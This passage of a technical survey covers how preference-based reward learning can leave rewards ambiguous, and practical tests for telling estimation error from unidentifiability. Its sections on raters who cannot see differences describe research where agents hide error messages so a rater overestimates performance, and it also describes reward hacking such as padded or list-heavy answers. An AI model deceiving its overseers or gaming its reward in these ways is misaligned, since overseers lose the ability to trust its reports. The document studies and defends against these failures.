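The result was tested in a simulation where the true means and standard deviations were known. Prompts and answers were random vectors of ten numbers, with 10,000 training examples, and each experiment ran with 20 random seeds. The model with anchors recovered both quantities, and the model trained on comparisons alone did not. Accuracy rose with the share of anchor labels available. Even with 40 per cent of the anchor labels wrong, the anchored model did better than the one without anchors. The simulation didn't vary the number of comparisons,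 so only the proof supports the claim that extra comparisons can't replace the anchors.

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and MultiPref, a data set of real preferences, anchors raised accuracy on the RewardBench test from 73.2 to 82.1 per cent. RewardBench measures how often a model picks the better of two answers, and rewards that differ only by a shift and a scale rank the answers identically. Removing this ambiguity therefore can't have improved the accuracy. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, so they probably reduced estimation error by supplying more information about which answers were good. The standard deviations that these automated labels determine also needn't match how much people disagree.

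In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let annotators label two options as equivalent or as incomparable, for instance when one driving style is faster and the other safer. If annotators had to choose one option, both situations could produce an even split of votes. In one version of their model with two objectives, the probability of "incomparable" is 17 per cent when the options are equal on both objectives, and 78 per cent when each is better by 2 on one objective. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the properties they want has a convex loss, which makes fitting harder.

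### Features that always occur together

Suppose that in every recorded comparison, each extra correct fact makes an answer one line longer. If the reward is a × facts + b × lines, the labels determine only a + b. A reward model with a = 0 and b = 1 fits the labels as well as one with a = 1 and b = 0, but a policy trained against the first model will pad its answers.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such mistakes systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that irrelevant features, noisy labels and partly hidden states all made the mistakes worse, and that policies trained on the learned rewards scored highly on those rewards but poorly on the true one. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) repeats a standard illustration from the video game CoinRun. The coin is always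 at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent may learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

Both examples are support gaps, because someone can write a long answer with few facts or put the coin on the left. Features can be hard to separate even when they aren't perfectly correlated. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, separating their weights takes about 50 times as many labels as if they were uncorrelated. Using a few pairs designed to break the correlation would take far fewer labels.

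Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give an example about topic and tone in which professional questions always get formal answers. The data contain no informal answers to professional questions, so whether people like them is unknown. This is a support gap, and an annotator can settle it by reading some. But comparing answers to the same prompt cannot reveal whether people value professional topics for their own sake, because every comparison holds the topic fixed and that preference is part of the prompt's free constant.

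Prompts can also be correlated with the people who rate the answers. In another of their examples, medical experts ask more niche questions than other users and also prefer answers full of jargon. If the data don't record who is an expert, they can't show whether jargon is preferred because the question is niche or because the rater is an expert. Collecting more ratings from users who write their own prompts wouldn't fix this, but assigning prompts to raters at random would.

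*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) automates the search for queries that separate features, though for robot arms rather than language models. A person who teaches a robot to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people. The program identifies the neglected features and discards what the demonstrations implied about them. It then chooses pairs of trajectories whose comparison should reveal most about the reward. Because its estimate for the laptop is already fairly certain, it tends to choose pairs that differ in how close the cup gets to people.

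In simulation, the learned rewards produced results 13.0 per cent better than standard active learning after 5 queries and 11.3 per cent better after 10. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after 4 queries. The method also improved the learned reward in a study with 12 people, though the researchers assigned the participants' preferences and told the program which feature was underspecified.

Merker and colleagues also tried telling people which feature to concentrate on. This helped the participants, but in simulations where demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance rose at first and then fell. The instruction quickly supplied information about the neglected feature, but it also limited what the answers could show. While someone considers only the distance from people, her answers give no information about two trajectories that are equal in that respect, or about how she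 would trade that distance against the distance from the laptop.

Some reward-model errors look like confusion between features, but people can easily correct them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that reverse their preference when someone adds a warning to the correct answer and a note that the wrong answer is "helpful and safe". The paper counts only changes that leave the human preference the same, so human labels on the altered pairs would contradict the reward model.

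### Raters who cannot see the difference

If a rater never perceives the difference between two features, her labels can't distinguish them, no matter how many she provides. The raters swayed by a confident tone are one example.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this with an example in which an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. The rater forms a belief about what happened, and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the expected return under that belief replacing the true return.

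Ordinary reward learning treats the rater's choices as judgements of what really happened, so it rewards whatever looks good in the log. Suppose the log is a fixed function of what happened, the learned policy isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policies don't look best to the rater. Lang and colleagues prove that the learned policy then has at least one of two faults. It may make the rater overestimate its performance more than an optimal policy would, for example by hiding errors. Or it may sacrifice real performance to correct an unfavourable impression, for example by printing long logs that nobody wants.

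Even if we know exactly what the rater believes, her labels may not settle the reward. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hid error messages, and she thinks the two cases are equally likely. If she values a success with visible errors at 6 and one with hidden errors at 2, she judges the log to be worth 4. Values of −10 and 18, respectively, give the same average, but a planner that used them would hide errors. The algebra is the same as for next-state redistribution, with the rater's beliefs in place of the transition probabilities.

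Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons leave two kinds of change to the returns undetermined. One is an added constant. The other is any change that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation and that some reward on states could produce. Sometimes no change meets both conditions, and the comparisons then determine every return up to a constant. This happens in another of their examples, where a log shows no message about an installation whether it succeeds or the agent skips it. The only change hidden from the rater there is one that no sum of rewards for individual states could produce.

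In four small simulated cases, Lang and colleagues tested a learner that took the rater's beliefs into account. It found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary reward learning found it in none. In one of the three, the ambiguity remained according to the theory, and Lang and colleagues attributed the success to luck.

Asking the same raters again, or others who see only the same log and hold the same beliefs, produces the same averages. A rater who also sees the commands is a new source of data, and so is a rater with different beliefs, even if those beliefs are no more accurate. For example, a second rater who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the errors were visible values the log at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6. The learner can combine this with the first rater's 4 to recover both values, 6 and 2, provided it knows each rater's beliefs and both raters also judge some outcome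 that they see in full.

An outcome check, such as running the installed software, shows whether the installation worked but not how much anyone minds hidden errors. To learn that, someone has to judge a case knowing that the agent hid errors. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements based on full information, which are hard to collect, with many easier ones based on partial information. They also suggest letting raters question the agent about what it did, though this works only if people can find out what the agent knows.

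### Modelling what the rater believes

Mistaken feedback can still be informative if the learner knows what the mistake was. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball and people watching the video thought it had grasped the ball. Their approval was mistaken because the hand was only hovering, but a learner that knew what they believed could correctly treat it as approval of grasping.

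In Lang and Forré's theory, each piece of behaviour has a list of true features, and the rater forms a list of believed features from each observation. She then adds up the values of the features on her list. The learner can recover the true return of every behaviour if each list of true features is a weighted sum of the rater's believed lists. If nothing else is known about the reward, this condition is also necessary.

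Suppose a programmer rates code on whether it works and whether it has a security hole. If she never suspects a hole, the learner can't infer from her ratings how bad she thinks one is. But if someone points out a hole in a working program and she rates it −20, compared with 5 for a working program she believes is safe, the learner can infer that a hole lowers her rating by 25. It can then give −20 to a working program with a hole she would have missed, even though she would have rated it 5.

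This requires the learner to work out for itself what the preference labels leave undetermined. The theory assumes that the learner knows the true features of every behaviour, which features the rater cares about, and what she believes after each observation. Lang and Forré relax this assumption by allowing any model of her beliefs that is flexible enough to represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but report no experiments.

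Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided the correct beliefs would determine the returns up to a constant. The size of the resulting error depends on how much the raters' beliefs differ. The two raters above put the chance of visible errors at 50 and 90 per cent, so an error of 0.1 in the gap between their judgements changes the inferred difference in value by 0.25. If the second rater had put the chance at 52 per cent, the same error would change the inferred difference by 5.

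The learner may also be unsure what happened. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that infers hidden states with an imperfect model of the environment. More comparisons shrink one term of its error bound but not the term caused by the imperfect model, which better data about the environment can reduce. The result assumes that errors about past states fade quickly enough.

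If we don't know a rater's beliefs, we can confuse them with her values. Suppose she values a silent log at 3 and a failed installation at 0. She may think the installation had a 50 per cent chance of working and value success at 6, or think it had a 75 per cent chance and value success at 4. Her judgements of silent logs can't distinguish these explanations, but we could do so by asking her how likely she thinks success is. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that a learner can't infer both how people choose and what they value without further assumptions.

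## Tests that tell the two failures apart

When a reward model leads to bad behaviour, an engineer has to decide whether to collect more labels of the same kind or look for a different kind of evidence. The theorems settle this only if the engineer knows exactly how the data are generated, and nobody knows this for human raters. Several practical tests can help, though each can mislead.

### Adding more of the same data

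The simplest test is to train the reward model on increasingly large samples from the same source and measure the error on the target task each time. Statistical errors usually shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the data halves the part of the error that more data can remove. Suppose the error is 0.5 with 100 labels, 0.35 with 400 and 0.275 with 1,600. If the drops, 0.15 and then 0.075, keep halving with each quadrupling, the error will level off at 0.2.

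A curve can also look flat because the data contain very little information about the direction that matters, so the error would start to fall only with a much larger sample. Calculating the curvature first shows how much data the test needs.

A real plateau may come from the model instead of the data source. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on the same set of human preferences. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. When they also gave the models each answer's length, its toxicity score, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt, the best score rose to 0.84. A program can compute all four from text that the models had already read, so at least part of the plateau came from the models and not from noisy labels.

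It therefore helps to plot a second curve, the error in predicting new answers from the same source. If the model is too small, this curve levels off above the lowest error the noise allows. Under observational equivalence, it falls to that level, while the error on the task stays the same. The engineer can estimate that level by asking annotators to label some pairs several times.

A weak search can produce a plateau too, because it stops finding mistakes that are still there. We can test for this by planting an error and checking whether the search finds it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) built a suitable reward in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It is correct everywhere in a maze except near one "mirage" state on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that state, and an expert is even less likely to reach it.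 But a policy trained on this reward had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. If a search misses the mirage, its failure to find other errors is weak evidence that there are none. Finding the mirage is only mildly reassuring, because other errors may be harder to find.

### Disagreement between reward models

Another test is to train several reward models on the same data and see where they disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did the classic study of this for language models in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on preference data. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out preferences. But for two reward models from different pretraining runs, the highest-scoring of 16 answers differed more than half the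 time. Disagreement also grew as a policy trained against one of the reward models, especially when the penalty for drifting from its starting point was weak.

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined the models in groups of five. On a summarisation task with best-of-N sampling, a larger reward model preferred the selected summaries to the starting model's in the following shares of cases:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
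| --- | --- |
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five, same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Average of five, different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

The ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't remove it, because all five members sometimes made the same mistake. About 8 per cent of the answers in one data set contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. On the summarisation task, training doubled the length of the output. An engineer could not have detected either change by monitoring disagreement among the members.

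Later work has mostly tried to make ensembles use less compute or make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several designs, including one network with several output layers, members that differ only in a small set of added weights, and a single model made by averaging the weights of several models. It reports that small sets of added weights worked better against reward hacking than separate output layers. This fits the earlier finding, since members that share more of the network can differ less.

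Disagreement can also be a false alarm, because two models' scores may differ only by a constant for each prompt, which comparisons don't determine. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that these undetermined constants make the median or minimum of an ensemble meaningless, so they trained their models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. In multi-step tasks, potential shaping causes the same problem.

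Agreement between models can be just as misleading when the reward is ambiguous. If every model is trained with the same penalty on large rewards, they may all converge to the same member of the equivalence class, and training more of them would only produce the same result.

The engineer learns more by comparing the answers the models predict the data source would give. In the two-state environment, the true reward and the shaped reward with Φ(B) = 10 predict the same demonstrations but very different comparisons of single steps. If the engineer can ask for such comparisons, a few will tell the two rewards apart.

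### Distances that ignore shaping and scale

To compare rewards directly, one has to remove the differences that don't matter. Gleave and colleagues do this with a distance called EPIC. It first replaces each reward with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action. Any potential cancels out of this expression. The distance between the two standard versions is then

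D = √( (1 − ρ)/2 )

where ρ is their correlation over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

In the two-state environment, suppose the true reward and the shaped reward with Φ(B) = 10 depend only on the current and next states. The correlation between the raw rewards is 0.02, but their standard versions are identical: −0.225 for staying in A, 0.225 for moving from A to B, 0.725 for staying in B and −0.725 for moving from B to A. The EPIC distance is therefore 0.

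If the two rewards are tables of states and actions instead, the distance depends on which transitions are covered. It is still 0 over the four transitions possible in training, but 0.67 over all eight combinations of state, action and next state. The larger distance is the useful warning, because a planner with this shaped table fails when A's two actions swap effects.

With full coverage, an EPIC distance of 0 guarantees the same optimal policies under any dynamics, but only if the discount factor stays the same. For small distances above 0, Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on the loss in return, but it can be very loose. In the two-state environment with uniform coverage, the bound is at least 640 times the distance. Since returns there range from 0 to 10, the bound is useful only when the distance is below about 0.016.

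The mirage reward shows what poor coverage does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 when the transitions came from random exploration and 0.00005 when they came from an expert. A mixture of the two often got round the wall and then wandered away from the goal, and with transitions from that mixture the distance was 0.40.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for evaluating learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate. This criticism is fair if those transitions will never happen, but if deployment makes them possible, the engineer needs to know about the inaccuracies.

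Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take the opposite approach and build the dynamics into the distance. One version begins with

c(R)(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] − V(s)

where V is the value function, under reward R, of any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. This removes next-state redistribution as well as shaping. Dividing by the length of c(R) removes the scale, and the distance is

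d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖

A STARC distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically under the dynamics and discount factor in the formula. Unlike EPIC, STARC also gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, measured as a fraction of the range of possible returns. But the distance has to be calculated again for each new environment. These are the results for two shaped reward tables, each compared with the true reward:

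| Shaped reward | Where the planner uses it | STARC distance | What the planner does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Φ(B) = 10 | Original environment, γ = 0.9 | 0 | Goes to B and stays |
| Φ(B) = 10 | A's actions swapped, γ = 0.9 | 0.78 | Never goes to B |
| Φ(B) = 10 | Original dynamics, γ = 0.5 | 0.24 | Goes to B and stays |
| Φ(B) = −10 | Original dynamics, γ = 0.5 | 0.93 | Leaves B |

In the third row, the distance is positive and the behaviour is correct because the two rewards agree on the best policy but rank some of the others differently. The distance of 0 in the first row may not hold elsewhere. Skalse and Abate prove that it can rise to the maximum of 1 for some rewards in the equivalence class.

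In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for this kind of STARC distance. The STARC distance is harder to estimate in large environments. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale that runs to 2. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward, so the ranking was right even though the numbers were far off. Anyone using the test should also measure a shaped copy in the same way, to learn what estimate to expect when the true distance is 0.

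Outside benchmarks the true reward is unknown, so an engineer can only compare learned rewards with one another. The engineer can fit two rewards to separate halves of the data and track the STARC distance between them as the data grow, both in the training environment and in the one where the planner will work. If both distances shrink towards zero, the problem was probably estimation error. If only the training distance shrinks, the data don't determine some part of the reward that matters for the task. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods and trusting the larger groups more. This is risky when all the methods use the same raters, because a bias in the raters would put all the learned rewards in the same wrong group.

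### Singular values

If the data are demonstrations from several environments, the engineer can check for ambiguity before collecting any. The rank condition for two experts gives a yes-or-no answer when the dynamics are known exactly. When the dynamics are estimated, small errors nearly always raise the rank, so the reward can pass the test even when it isn't identifiable. Rolland and colleagues guard against this by requiring σ, the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, to exceed ε √(2|A|) · max(γ₁, γ₂), where ε is the largest error in any estimated transition matrix. (Their theorem calls σ an eigenvalue, but the matrix isn't square and the proof uses singular values.) An error in a matrix can't move any singular value by more than the size of the error, so if σ is above this threshold, the true value can't be zero.

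In the half-speed environment, every action fails half the time. An expert there with a discount factor of 18/19 reveals nothing new, so the true σ is 0. If the engineer estimates the success rate as 52 per cent instead of 50, the estimated σ is 0.0017, and a computer would report full rank. But ε is 0.04, so the threshold is 0.04 × 2 × 0.947 = 0.076. The estimated σ is below this, so the test correctly does not certify the pair.

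With a discount factor of 0.9, the same expert does identify the reward up to a constant, and σ is 0.042. To certify this, the engineer needs ε below about 0.023. Rolland and colleagues' sampling bound implies that about 17,000 observations of each action in the half-speed environment are enough for that accuracy with 95 per cent confidence. With fewer observations, the pair may fail the test even if it does identify the reward, so a failure doesn't prove that the reward is ambiguous. A pass isn't a guarantee either, because the test assumes that the experts share one reward and follow the softmax formula with known discount factors.

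### Planning with several fitted rewards

The engineer may only need to know whether the remaining ambiguity in the reward changes what the planner does. To test this, the engineer can collect several rewards that fit the data equally well, plan with each in the environments where the system will work, and compare the policies.

Comparing policies only in the training environment isn't enough. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is available, the agent correctly chooses A. If A becomes unreachable, it chooses C, the user's least preferred option.

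It is also important to train each policy from scratch, because a policy trained alongside a reward can perform well even when the reward is faulty. In one maze test of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the policies trained alongside the reward had returns of about −5, close to the best possible. New policies trained on the finished rewards got between −27 and −31 in the same maze.

Two policies may differ because training is unreliable, so the engineer can train twice on the same reward to see how much the results vary. They may also differ in ways that don't matter, for example by taking two equally short routes. To check for this, the engineer can score every policy under every fitted reward. If all the policies score nearly the same under each reward, their differences are harmless as measured by those rewards.

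The main weakness of the test is that its result depends on which rewards are tried. With a discount factor of 0.5, someone who tried only the true reward and the shaped one with Φ(B) = 10 would conclude that the ambiguity is harmless. But Φ(B) = −10 fits the demonstrations equally well and makes the agent leave B. Training with different random seeds may never produce that third reward. It is safer to search for the reward that fits the data but makes the current plan look worst. This is an adversarial search over rewards instead of inputs, and it needs no new labels.

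For demonstrations in a small environment, a single check of the rank condition for transfer applies to every reward fitted to them. Rolland and colleagues check the condition first and train a policy for the new environment only if it holds.

### Choosing what to do next

None of these tests can detect a mistake that all the raters share, because a reward that copies the mistake fits their labels perfectly. The procedure therefore begins with an outside check.

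1. Take some behaviour that the reward model rates highly and show it to someone who can see what really happened, or use tasks with known answers. If the raters approve of behaviour that the better-informed judge rejects, more labels from the same raters won't help. The engineer needs **a new data source**.
2. Check how well the reward model predicts new answers from the existing source. If it does worse than the noise explains and extra data doesn't help, try a larger model, better inputs or a stronger search.
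3. Plan with a deliberately varied set of fitted rewards in the environments where the system will work. If every policy does nearly as well as the best one under every reward, **neither more queries nor a new source** is needed for this task. A new environment or discount factor means repeating this step.
4. If the policies differ in ways that matter, take two rewards that lead to different policies and look for a permitted query on which they predict different answers. If there is one, **more adversarial or actively chosen queries** can decide between them, and the curvature gives a rough idea of the cost.
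5. If there is no such query, or the answers would cost too much, look for **a new data source** on which the two rewards do make clearly different predictions. For demonstrations, the singular values can help to choose the second environment or discount factor. For language models, it may be enough to let annotators reject every answer.
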